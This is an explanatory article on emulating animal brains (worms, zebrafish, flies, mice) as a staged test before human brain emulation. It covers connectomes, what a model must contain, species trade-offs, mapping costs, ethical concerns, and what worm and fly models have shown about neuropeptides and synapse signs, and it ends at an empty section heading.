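# Emulating animals before humans: what tests on worms, flies and mice can and cannot show

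## What is an animal emulation, and why make one before a human?

A brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce the inner workings of one brain, and so to behave as that brain's owner would. An animal emulation does this for a worm, fish, fly or mouse. People who hope to emulate human brains mostly expect to start with animals, and many would make success there a condition of going further. Under this policy, called staged validation, an emulation method must work in simple animals before anyone applies it to more complex ones, and finally to people. How much reassurance the policy offers depends on what animal tests can detect, which depends on how an emulation is made.

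Brains process information mainly through neurons, cells that signal to one another. A neuron signals by firing a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second. At a synapse, the junction between two neurons, a spike in one cell usually releases chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to fire. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses.

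Wiring alone doesn't determine what a brain will do. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine, change how whole groups of neurons respond. In their roadmap for the field, *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) counted more than 200 known neuromodulators and expected biologists to find more. The wiring also keeps changing because of plasticity, the changes in neurons and synapses by which a brain learns. A model without plasticity might act like the animal for a while, but it couldn't learn.

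### From a living animal to a running model

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest recent account of the process. Researchers first record the living animal's neurons, either with fine electrodes or by making active cells glow and filming them through a microscope. In some experiments they also switch chosen neurons on or off with light and watch how the others react, which reveals causes, whereas recording alone reveals only correlations. The recordings help modellers set the numbers in the model and later check it, but a fair check needs recordings that the modellers did not use to set those numbers.

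After the animal dies, technicians fix its brain chemically, remove it, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image every section, usually with an electron microscope. This imaging is the scan, and at present it destroys the brain. Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron from one section to the next. Its typical mistakes are splitting one neuron into pieces and fusing two neurons into one, which people then find and correct. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron.

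The resulting connectome lacks much of the chemical detail, because electron microscopes mainly show shapes. The images show little about which receptors are at a synapse, and receptors affect how strongly one neuron drives another. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue with a polymer until ordinary light microscopes can make out synapses. It also lets researchers label particular proteins.

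Modellers next write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs. If they have recordings, they adjust the equations until the model fires much as the animal did. Otherwise they must infer the values from structure, which leaves much uncertain. The last step is embodiment, connecting the brain model to a simulated or robotic body that senses and moves. This step can fail even when the brain model is good, so an emulated mouse that can't walk may still have an accurate brain model. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that some learned control of movement resides in the spinal cord. If a team scanned only the brain and attached a generic cord, the simulated body might be nearly paralysed and need the equivalent of months of rehabilitation.

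The animal or person that was scanned, called the original, is dead before the model first runs. Researchers can't then test the original in a new maze, so any of its behaviour they want to compare with the model's has to be recorded before it dies.

### Emulation and simulation

In this field, a "simulation" is a model that matches a system's outputs, whatever goes on inside it. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing their internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom define the distinction mathematically. Suppose a brain's state $x(t)$ changes by a rule $f$ that takes in the current state and the inputs $I$, so that $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$, and its output is $O(t) = g(x(t))$. A second system, with rules $F$ and $G$, simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates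 the brain if $F$ is also the same rule as $f$, apart from a relabelling of the states. The outputs then agree because the same process produces them, rather than because $G$ was cleverly chosen.

Taken strictly, this definition would rule out emulating brains at all. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny difference at the start grows until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulated mouse could then fail to turn left when the original would have, as long as it stayed within the range of things the original might have done.

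Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. Such a model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, though, it would probably invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer would either recall the event or report having no memory of it. A diary holds too little information to determine which brain wrote it, because a great many different brains could have written the same pages. A modeller with hours of video of one fly walking would have much the same problem.

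### What counts as an emulation, and how good it is

Zanichelli and colleagues set a lower bar, which they call a minimal brain emulation. A model that clears it has:

- a complete connectome with verified synapses
- coverage of roughly the whole body, beyond the brain alone
- diverse cell types, possibly including cells other than neurons
- full plasticity, with connections that grow and disappear
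- neurons divided into compartments, where simpler models treat each neuron as a point
- several neuromodulator systems that interact, with feedback
- time steps of microseconds or less

That minimum is demanding, and its details aren't quite settled. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons asks only for milliseconds in the last item. In the 2026 essay on building brains, Schons lists fewer necessary components and says no existing model has all of them, but the company Eon already advertises a fruit fly as "the first digital animal" in *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*.

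Zanichelli and colleagues rate what a model does on four scales, separately from what it contains. Each scale runs from nothing up through three levels.

| Scale | First level | Second level | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Simple responses to a stimulus | Feedback between neural systems | Complex behaviour |
| Personality | Basic traits | Scattered traits | A full profile |
| Novel situations | Some behaviour in familiar conditions | All behaviour in familiar conditions | Behaviour in unfamiliar conditions too |
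| Learning horizon | Seconds | Days | Years |

The choice of animal limits how far up these scales a test can go. A fruit fly lives for about two months, so tests on flies can't cover learning over years, and tests on mice barely can.

Clearing the lower bar shows nothing about fidelity, which is how closely an emulation matches its original on stated measures. Zanichelli and colleagues are explicit about this. The criteria are a list of ingredients, and a model can contain every one of them with the wrong values filled in. According to Schons's guide, a single detailed neuron can easily have 50,000 adjustable numbers, often more than the available data can pin down, and modellers may find several incompatible settings that fit equally well. Two models could share a flawless connectome, meet every criterion and match the recordings used to fit them, and then behave differently the first time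 something new happened. At most one of them would be right about the original. (Confusingly, the guide applies the label "biologically faithful" to models that meet much the same list, which is the very inference that Zanichelli and colleagues, Schons among them, decline to draw.)

### The argument for going through animals

Sandberg, in an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, expected that making a human emulation would probably destroy the original brain, which the article likens to assisted suicide with unknown odds of success. If a team skipped the animals and scanned a human volunteer, it could redo faulty modelling from the saved images, but it could not rescan the brain if the fixative had washed away a molecule that mattered.

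The faulty model might also be a person. Sandberg told Live Science that early scans could lead to "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". It is unclear whether it would be right to switch them off, or to store them while trying to make a better version. Gizmodo quotes Sandberg on a worse possibility, an emulation that has rights but whose life is not worth living, or that can't express its wishes. There would be more than one failure, because builders normally try many versions of a model and keep the best. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, counts discarding imperfect emulations as an ethical problem.

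If a mistake ruins the emulation of a fly, the loss is a fly rather than a person. Whether an emulated fly or mouse could itself suffer is a separate moral question. Many of the mistakes should be the same as in a human emulation, since fixing, slicing, tracing and fitting work in broadly similar ways across species. Researchers can also train an animal before the scan and later check whether the emulation shows the effects of that training.

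Ethics aside, small animals are the only ones in which researchers can hope to record most of the brain's neurons at once, and so compare a model with its original nearly cell by cell. Zanichelli and colleagues do not expect this to be possible in mammals for the foreseeable future. They recommend collecting everything measurable in worms, young zebrafish and flies, learning from these animals which biological details matter, and applying the lessons to larger brains. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) makes the stronger claim that researchers must learn which structures are essential before they scale up to mammals. If that is right, a human emulation will always rest partly on evidence from other species.

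The sequence comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It starts with pieces of nervous system such as a retina, then moves to a worm like *C. elegans*, which has a fixed number of neurons. They thought researchers might skip the worm. Next is a snail or an insect, which can learn. At this stage they propose checking whether the emulation of an animal trained before scanning keeps the trained responses. Emulating mice or rats would show that the method works on a mammal's brain. Larger mammals, the last step before humans, would give more information about how well individuality, memory and skills survive, and would allow "investigation of safety concerns", a phrase they don't explain.

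Their reasons were mainly practical, since engineers usually test a technique on a small scale before scaling it up. The workshop had deliberately set ethics aside. The argument from harm came from Sandberg's later work, especially *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg 2014), which discusses the treatment of both animal and human emulations.

The roadmap also ranks kinds of success. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of its species. An "individual" emulation resembles its own original more than any other brain, to the point that someone who knew the animal could recognise it. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because modellers will have to pool data from many animals to get enough. This is a weak point in the plan, because generic flies and mice would show that the method can produce working animals of those species but would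 give a volunteer very little evidence about whether the model made from their scan would be them.

Success in animals also would not guarantee that the first human emulation worked properly. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys and then turns to humans. Its first human emulation, Emma, starts out incoherent, and while the company repairs her by trial and error, she passes through a state resembling dreams or psychosis in which she is plausibly conscious. Bradley and Saad use the case to make a moral argument, not a forecast, but it is hard to see what in the monkey stage would have prevented this outcome. Animal emulations can expose errors that brains have in common, but anything peculiar to human brains would first be tested in a human emulation.

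### What changes if AI does the building

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that powerful AI might speed up neuroscience and help develop emulations. Some of this has since happened. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing tool from Google Research, cuts human proofreading about eightyfold. Schons doubts that such gains will extend to the whole process, because much of it is tissue handling, whose pace depends on chemistry and physics.

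Having AI do even part of the work changes what people know about the result. Someone who corrects a tracing by hand sees the evidence while doing it. If an AI traced the neurons, chose the equations and fitted the values, it could deliver a model that no person had examined and that would be almost impossible to examine afterwards. At 50,000 numbers per neuron, a model of a fly's roughly 140,000 neurons would contain seven billion numbers, and a model of a human's 86 billion neurons would contain more than four quadrillion. A person could rarely tell whether one of those numbers was right by looking at it alone, because so many combinations fit the same data.

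Emulation is designed to work without a theory of the brain, though one might help. Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that builders can copy a brain from its parts and their local rules, with little idea of how the whole produces intelligence. They presented this as a reason to think emulation is feasible, but it also makes an emulation harder to check, because the method supplies no theory of why a brain works to test the model against.

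People could still check parts of the emulation directly, by comparing samples of the tracing with the original images or confirming that the model includes the neuromodulators it is supposed to include. But they would have to judge whether those parts together reproduce this particular mouse from what the model does, for instance whether it runs the maze that the mouse had learned. With animals, they can make this a meaningful test by deciding what the original learns, withholding the records from the builder, and scanning another animal if the result is unclear.

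## Which animals should come first?

An animal is useful for testing an emulation method if researchers can measure it thoroughly and if success with it would be some evidence that the method could work in people. The animals that are easiest to measure tend to be the least like people. The worm *C. elegans* is the easiest animal to map completely, but its brain is less like a human's than that of any other animal researchers seriously plan to emulate. The mouse has a mammal's brain, but nobody can record more than a percent or two of its neurons at once. The best animal to start with therefore depends on what researchers most need to learn.

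### What to look for

To build an emulation, researchers need a complete wiring map of the animal's brain. They also need recordings of most of its neurons' activity, preferably from the same individual, because the wiring alone doesn't determine many of the model's parameters. To test the emulation, they need an animal with a wide range of behaviours, since a small set is easy to imitate. If the animal learns measurably, they can teach it something before the scan and check whether the emulation remembers it. If it has stable individual habits, they can test whether the emulation matches that individual as well as the species. The remaining criteria are similarity to the human brain, cost, and the moral stakes for the animals used and for any emulations that can suffer.

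The table compares the five species that Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed on these criteria. Most entries come from their survey, but the costs come from Schons, who assumes software will soon do nearly all the proofreading. The last row is only a rough ordering because the survey does not cover ethics.

| | Worm | Larval zebrafish | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | About 100,000 | 139,255 in the female brain; about 166,700 in the male brain and nerve cord | About 70 million | About 86 billion |
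| Wiring map | Complete, for about ten individuals | Brain scanned; proofreading unfinished in 2025 | Complete, for both sexes | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | 1 mm³ of cortex, under a millionth of the brain |
| Neurons recorded at once | About half | About 80%, roughly once a second | Most of the brain, but not cell by cell | About 1 million, all in the cortex | Hundreds at most |
| Natural behaviour | Crawling, searching for food | Swimming, hunting, escaping | Flying, fighting, courtship | Navigation, social ranks, care of young | Full human range |
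| Learning | Links cues to food or harm | Gets used to repeated stimuli; avoids places linked to shocks | Remembers rejection and past fights; copies other flies | Learns places; adapts to changes | Includes language |
| Individuality | Little | Limited at the age usually recorded | Stable quirks, such as a bias to the left | Stable differences in anxiety and sociability | Full personality |
| Similarity to human brain | Low | Vertebrate | Low, though its neurons spike | Mammal | Same species |
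| Cost of a new map | Not estimated | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Hundreds of millions for the first | About $100 billion for the first |
| Moral stakes | Lowest | Disputed | Disputed | High | Highest |

### What each animal adds

The Allen Institute, a research organisation that employs one of the survey's authors, describes the five species as increasingly complex. Their neuron counts do increase, but the zebrafish larva and the fly each do some things better than the other.

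Researchers think few of the worm's neurons spike. Many signal with voltages that rise and fall smoothly, so success with a worm would be little evidence that the same methods can emulate the spikes that human brains mostly use. A zebrafish larva has spiking neurons in a vertebrate brain, and it is transparent, so a microscope can film most of those neurons through the skin, though too slowly to catch single spikes. Larvae also grow so quickly that a difference of hours in age can alter the brain, which makes it hard to combine data from several fish. At five or six days old, when researchers usually record them, larvae have little memory or individuality to test.

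An adult fly is more stable and does far more. Automated analysis of its postures has identified over 100 distinct behavioural states. Genetically identical flies differ in whether they tend to turn left or right and in how strongly light attracts them, and these differences last for days. The fly is the smallest animal in the table for which testers could seriously ask whether an emulation had copied an individual. But its brain is less like a mammal's than the fish's is, and the air tubes running through the fly's brain scatter light, which makes the brain hard to film cell by cell.

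Until recently, anyone modelling a whole fly had to combine a brain map from one fly with a map of the nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, from another. Two maps published in 2026 each cover the brain and nerve cord of a single fly. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* describes the one from June, which has around 160,000 neurons. The researchers found that each leg's own circuits mostly control its movement, so an emulation of the brain alone would lack much of the circuitry a fly uses to walk.

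According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the September map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types from a male fly and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour to reconstruct. Anyone can download it. Just under 5% of the neurons in the male brain either have no female counterpart or take a different form in females, but they connect so widely that 12% of the male's neurons are wired differently. Most of the sex-specific neurons are in regions that help make decisions and control behaviour. It would therefore be unfair to test an emulation built from the female map on the courtship song, which males perform.

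Researchers do not yet have enough complete maps of either sex to show how much one fly normally differs from another. They also lack a map matched to extensive recordings from the same fly, and Zanichelli and colleagues list making one among the projects still to do.

The mouse adds a cortex, a lifespan of two or three years and a much richer social life. But light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can resolve single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 mm of a mouse's brain. Modellers will have to infer what most of its neurons do from their wiring and molecules, as they would for a person. The mouse is therefore the first animal on which they can test the method that a human emulation would need, which seems a better reason for including it than its general resemblance to people.

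### Two proposals for where to begin

Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, proposed insects as an intermediate goal because researchers had neither the data nor the computing power to emulate a human brain. Collins wanted to combine measured wiring with detailed equations for the currents in each part of a neuron, and to add a rougher simulation of the rest of the insect's body. Collins contrasted this with the Human Brain Project, a large European programme that filled in typical connections where it had no measured ones. The main argument was that a working virtual insect would show that emulation is possible, and funders might then stop dismissing mammal and human emulation as too ambitious. Insects also do a lot with few neurons, so their circuits might be useful in robots and AI.

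At the time, researchers had imaged a whole fly brain but had not finished tracing it. The mapping half of the proposal has since gone well, though the modelling half is much further behind. In UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, Sebastian Seung, who co-led the female brain map, calls the fly brain a milestone on the way to a mouse map.

Zanichelli and colleagues also expect a validated small emulation to help justify spending on mammals, but their "detail-first" strategy is mainly meant to find out what an emulation needs. Nobody knows whether a faithful emulation must include the direct electrical links between neurons, the brain's non-neuronal cells, or the exact receptors at each synapse. Guessing wrong would be expensive in a mammal. In a small animal, a team could build the most detailed model it can, then see which details it can remove without making the model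 worse.

The strategy requires the recordings, the wiring and the molecular data to come from the same individual. If the wiring came from one fish and the activity from another, a bad prediction might only reflect differences between the two fish. To avoid this, a collaboration between Harvard, Google Research and the Janelia research campus filmed about 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva for two hours, under nine sets of conditions, and then scanned the same larva's brain. Schons puts the cost at more than $10 million since 2019, and expects later datasets to be much cheaper.

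Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to develop technology for mammals while they work on small animals: cheaper mapping, ways to infer a neuron's activity from its structure, and computers with enough memory for large models. Doing both at once saves time, but the tools for a mouse could be ready before anyone knows which details matter. A policy of staged validation would then have to hold back teams that were technically able to go ahead.

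The summary of the State of Brain Emulation Report estimates that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Schons estimates around $100 million and considers zebrafish the most likely candidate. A smaller project in the summary, which would spend more than $10 million to record, scan and compare 5 to 20 individual insects, may be better value for testing. Without that comparison, a tester who found that an emulated fly closely matched its original couldn't tell whether it would match any other fly just as well.

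### Can builders skip the worm?

Sandberg and Bostrom thought they might, and the table gives some support. Worms have few behaviours and little individuality. They also rely heavily on chemical signals that bypass synapses, and their genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, about one for each neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues accept that extrapolating from worms to other animals is hard.

The worm is also harder to study than its size suggests. Schons points out that a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its width every second, and its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. This is partly why researchers have recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at once, a smaller share than in the zebrafish, which has over 300 times as many neurons. If a team failed to emulate a worm, the cause might be a recording problem that doesn't arise in other species.

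Davy Deng, a doctoral student in Edward Boyden's laboratory at MIT, takes the opposite view, calling the worm the most promising and scientifically grounded route to whole brain emulation in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for decades and still can't emulate it, which Deng takes as evidence that wiring alone is not enough. Deng would also map the chemical signature of every connection and image the whole animal as it behaves. Boyden, Konrad Kording and others have proposed a programme to measure how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs.

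The worm's great advantage is that it may be the only animal in which a team could measure nearly everything that might matter and run the resulting model on an ordinary computer. Researchers also have about ten complete wiring maps, which let them study how individuals vary. As many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

Dropping the worm from the research would be a mistake, because it is a good animal for finding out which details matter. The case for making it a compulsory first stage is much weaker. Failing to emulate a worm could delay fly emulation for reasons that have nothing to do with flies, and succeeding would leave spiking and individuality almost untested.

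### The gap between fly and mouse

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly and, by the State of Brain Emulation Report's figures, 10,000 times the brain volume. The obvious way to bridge this gap is to emulate an animal in between, and two candidates have been suggested.

Honeybees can count, remember things for months, which is longer than most fruit flies live, and dance to tell other bees where food is. Testers could place a feeder, let a bee find it, and check whether her dance pointed the right way. That is about as close as any animal in this range comes to reporting what it knows. But Collins, who makes the case for bees' abilities, doubted that the mapping methods of 2018 would scale to them easily. The first full scan of a fly brain took more than a month of continuous imaging, with 7,050 slices at around seven minutes each.

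*Danionella* is a genus of tiny fish that stay transparent as adults. Transparency is also the zebrafish's main advantage, but zebrafish usually become too dark to film within a week or two of fertilisation. Researchers could train an adult *Danionella* over a longer period and film its brain as it learned, and an adult's brain no longer changes as quickly as a young fish's. Zanichelli and colleagues mention bees and *Danionella* only as species their survey did not cover.

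Either would make a good addition, but neither is really halfway. Both have fewer than a million neurons, so the mouse would still have at least 70 times as many. An adult zebrafish, with about 10 million, comes closer to the middle, but its brain is up to 2 mm thick and 4.5 mm long. Schons expects that modellers won't have complete recordings of any brain larger than a cubic millimetre, so an adult zebrafish would pose much the same problem as a mouse.

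That problem is the main obstacle, and emulating another species may not be the best way to overcome it. Researchers could instead practise inferring activity from structure where they can check the answer. For example, they could give modellers a fly's wiring and molecules, hold back the recordings, and see how well the modellers predicted them. They could then repeat the exercise on a piece of mouse brain. The MICrONS consortium has already recorded about 75,000 neurons in one mouse's visual cortex over six days and scanned a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. A piece of cortex doesn't behave, and most of its input comes from outside the piece, but the test would show whether rules learned in small animals work at all in a mammal.

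### What a mouse would cost

In 2023 Wellcome, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map a whole mouse brain. According to Schons, the estimate was that imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 to $21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops mapping tools, adds about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons automatically. It says proofreading makes up more than 95% of the total, but by its own figures this is true only at the top of the range.

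Proofreading is the largest part of the work of mapping a mouse brain because mouse neurons are so large and branch so much. The female fly brain took 33 person-years to proofread, and Wellcome estimated that a mouse brain would take around 100,000. That is about 3,000 times as much labour, though the mouse brain has only about 500 times as many neurons.

If Google's PATHFINDER software cut proofreading eightyfold across a whole mouse brain, the estimated proofreading cost would fall from $7 to $21 billion to about $90 to $260 million, roughly the cost of the imaging. Expansion microscopy could make the imaging cheaper too. E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to trace by having each one produce its own combination of up to 18 marker proteins, which software can use as a barcode to follow the neuron across gaps in the tracing. Schons now thinks a mouse map could be made in about five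 years for $100 million, but elsewhere in the same essay puts the cost of the first map in the low hundreds of millions and later ones in the tens of millions.

The higher figure for the first map seems safer, because nobody has yet used these methods on anything close to a whole mouse brain. E11 Bio's demonstration improved automatic tracing eightfold in a block of about 0.01 cubic millimetres, and a mouse brain is more than 40,000 times larger. The McGovern Institute's article still gives an estimate of 10 to 15 years for a mouse map.

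A map is also only part of an emulation. Schons budgets about $1 billion for the first convincing mouse emulation, provided that emulating a smaller animal has already succeeded, and warns that the true cost could be ten times higher. The budget for a human emulation is tens of billions, which would be enough only if equipment prices keep falling, because Schons thinks a first human map alone would cost $100 billion at current prices.

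### Is a primate stage needed?

Sandberg and Bostrom placed larger mammals between mice and humans. More recent plans mostly go straight from mice to humans, though a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, a bigger jump than from fly to mouse.

There are scientific reasons to emulate a primate after mice and before humans. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a study which found that neurons in macaque cortex receive two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than equivalent mouse neurons. A rule for inferring activity from wiring could therefore work in mice and fail in people. Mice are also a poor guide to human vision, because a person with their eyesight would be legally blind. And a small monkey such as a marmoset would be much cheaper to map than a person. At the same resolution, images of a mouse brain would fill about 1 exabyte (a billion gigabytes), a marmoset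 brain 11.6, a macaque brain 208 and a human brain 2,000 or more.

The objection to emulating monkeys before humans is moral. The more a monkey's brain resembles a person's, the more a test on it can reveal, but the more likely it is that the monkey and its emulation can suffer as a person would. A primate stage would risk creating damaged monkey minds in order to avoid creating damaged human ones, and researchers would probably have to train, operate on and kill a number of monkeys first. The tests would still not cover language.

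Researchers could answer some of the scientific worry without emulating a monkey. Surgeons sometimes remove living brain tissue from patients, for instance to treat epilepsy, and neuroscientists can keep slices of it alive and record from single neurons. They could then map the same slices and check whether the rules that worked in mice predict how these human neurons respond. If the rules failed, researchers would have reason to fix them before emulating a monkey or human brain. If the rules held, the case for a primate stage would be weaker, though slices can't show whether the method scales up to a whole primate brain. It makes sense to put off the decision about a primate stage until there are results from mice, and to prefer marmosets to macaques if it goes ahead.

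## What have worm, fly and mouse models shown about the detail a scan must capture?

Every model of an animal's brain so far leaves out most of the biology. If a model still predicts what the animal's neurons do, the missing details probably mattered little for the behaviour tested. If it fails, its errors can show which details to add. Models of worms, flies and mice have given quite different results, and the worm has been one of the hardest to model accurately, even though it has the fewest neurons.

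### The worm: a complete map and no convincing model

Researchers have had a wiring map of *C. elegans* since 1986. They spent about a decade tracing it by hand, as part of a plan to explain how the worm's genes, wiring and behaviour fit together. Jain and Lichtman (2026) write in *From Pixels to Minds* that this synthesis has remained elusive. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, the early map had a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly, and people who assembled full wiring diagrams from it assumed without good reason that some neurons were typical of others. Missing wires are no longer the main difficulty, because by 2021 researchers had completed eight more maps in two years.

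In the 2010s the OpenWorm project combined the worm's wiring with models of its body and ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane. BAAIWorm, a newer model by Chinese researchers, added a closed loop, in which the simulated worm's movements change what it senses and so affect how it moves next. Schons considers both remarkable given their small budgets, but describes their behaviour as limited and often inaccurate. OpenWorm's builders knew which neurons connect, but for most pairs nobody had measured what one neuron does to the other.

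Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, made those measurements across the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to purple light and glow when active. They held each worm still under a microscope and stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds while filming the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all pairs in the head. In 6% of those pairs, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

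Randi and colleagues tested whether the wiring could predict these responses. They simulated the whole network, because a signal can pass between two neurons through others as well as through their direct synapses. They took the strengths of connections from synapse counts, estimated from gene activity which connections excite and which inhibit, and made standard assumptions about timing. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the model's predictions of the size of each response were worse than guessing the average every time. When the researchers instead chose the strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, without adding new connections, the match improved but was still poor.

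Some of the missing signals travel outside the synapses. A neuron can release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the fluid around it and act on any cell with the right receptor. The worm neuron RID has only a few weak synapses onto other cells, yet when Randi and colleagues stimulated it, three types of neuron responded that, judging by the wiring, should not have. The shortest wired routes to them depend on synapses with a single point of contact, which appear in only one of four worm maps. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, the responses shrank or disappeared. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate entirely outside synapses. In some cases the signal took less than a second, so neuropeptides can carry fast signals as well as slowly adjust the worm's state.

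Neuropeptides can't be the whole explanation, however. The wiring predicted responses better in the mutants than in normal worms, as it should if neuropeptides were part of the problem, but still predicted them badly. The rest of the mismatch might come from wrong assumptions in the model, or from learning and internal states that had changed how strongly the neurons affected one another. The worms were also far from normal, since they couldn't move during the experiment and came from a strain that crawls at a fifth of the usual speed or less. Randi and colleagues suggest that neuropeptides may be unusually effective in a worm because they have so little distance to drift.

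A scan with molecular labels might show which cells make each neuropeptide and which have its receptor. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps these signalling connections for the worm. A modeller would still need to know how strongly each signal acts.

In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (The Transmitter, 2025), Boyden and Kording argue that existing worm data are too few to model the whole worm and come from different animals. To find out what detail a scan must capture, they propose stimulating neurons singly and in groups while recording the rest of the nervous system, then preserving the same worm and mapping its wiring and molecules.

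Researchers could build two kinds of model from the results. One would calculate each neuron's behaviour from its molecules, and the other would use only the measured relation between each neuron's inputs and outputs. The second kind is no help with a human brain, because nobody could stimulate every neuron in a living person. But modellers who try to infer the same relations from the worm's molecules alone could use it to check their results. Boyden and Kording also suggest a test that requires a model with ion channels. Researchers would remove one channel from the model and check its predictions against worms that lack the gene for that channel.

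### The fly: a whole brain with one fitted number

A much cruder model has done surprisingly well in flies. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons of the female fly brain as if they were all identical. They used the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest models that still produces spikes. It reduces a neuron to the voltage across its membrane. Inputs push the voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards a resting level, and if it reaches a threshold the neuron fires and resets. For neuron $i$ with voltage $v_i$, the rule is

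$$T\,\frac{dv_i}{dt} = g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})$$

Here $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts, and $T$, set to 20 milliseconds, determines how quickly the voltage leaks. The term $g_i$ is the input now acting on neuron $i$. When another neuron $j$ fires, $g_i$ jumps by $w_{ji}$ after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, then fades over the next several milliseconds. If $v_i$ reaches −45 millivolts, neuron $i$ fires, drops back to −52 millivolts and does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds.

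The wiring map enters the model through $w_{ji}$, the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$ multiplied by 0.275 millivolts, with a minus sign if $j$ is inhibitory. With these values, a resting neuron fires only if spikes arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses at almost the same moment, or through fewer synapses repeatedly. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a wiring map gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delay or the electrical properties of the cells. Shiu and colleagues took the delay and electrical properties from earlier work on flies. They chose the strength of 0.275 millivolts per synapse so that strongly stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons would drive a particular feeding muscle's motor neuron to about 80% of its maximum rate.

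The motor neuron lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When the researchers stimulated the sugar sensors in the model, the motor neuron fired in every run, but after they shuffled the strengths of the connections, it fired in only 1 run out of 100. In the largest test, they activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, in the model and then with light in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 types that it predicted would have no effect, 4 lifted the proboscis.

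Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% were right. That slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because 106 of the predictions came from the test just described, in which most types had no effect. Always predicting "no effect" would have scored 87% on that test, compared with the model's 95%. Without that test, they put the accuracy at 84%.

Some of the individual successes are more convincing than the average. The model predicted that one class of taste neuron, previously thought to make flies like low concentrations of salt, would suppress feeding, though not strongly enough to stop a fly from taking very sweet food. Experiments confirmed both predictions. The model was also right about the circuit for cleaning the antennae, which the researchers had not used to set the strength per synapse. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a neuron that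 triggers cleaning, one group through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly. The second group apparently also excites inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect, which could not be guessed from the direct connections alone.

The fly model's failures are just as useful. Activating a neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but the model doesn't reproduce this. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom silences a second neuron that normally holds feeding back. In the model no neuron fires until something stimulates it, so Phantom has nothing to silence. The model also failed to predict that flies need a neuron called Usnea for normal feeding. Disabling a gene in Usnea that cells use to make neuropeptides had the same effect as silencing the neuron. So neuropeptides can make a wiring-based model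 wrong in flies as well as in worms.

The model's accuracy doesn't depend much on the exact strength of its synapses. Making them all 30% weaker or stronger, and adjusting the sensory input to compensate, lowered accuracy from 91% to 85% and 88% respectively. Errors about which synapses excite and which inhibit did more damage. Glutamate, a common signalling chemical, excites some fly neurons and inhibits others, depending on their receptors. Shiu and colleagues assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed the opposite, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the share of false alarms in the test of 106 types rose from 1% to 16%.

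These results all concern simple reflexes. Each run lasted one simulated second, and the model can't learn or become hungry. The results show that wiring with roughly correct excitatory and inhibitory signs captures a great deal about short, well-defined responses, but they can't show that the same information would be enough for the rest of a fly's behavior.

### Letting a task fill in the blanks

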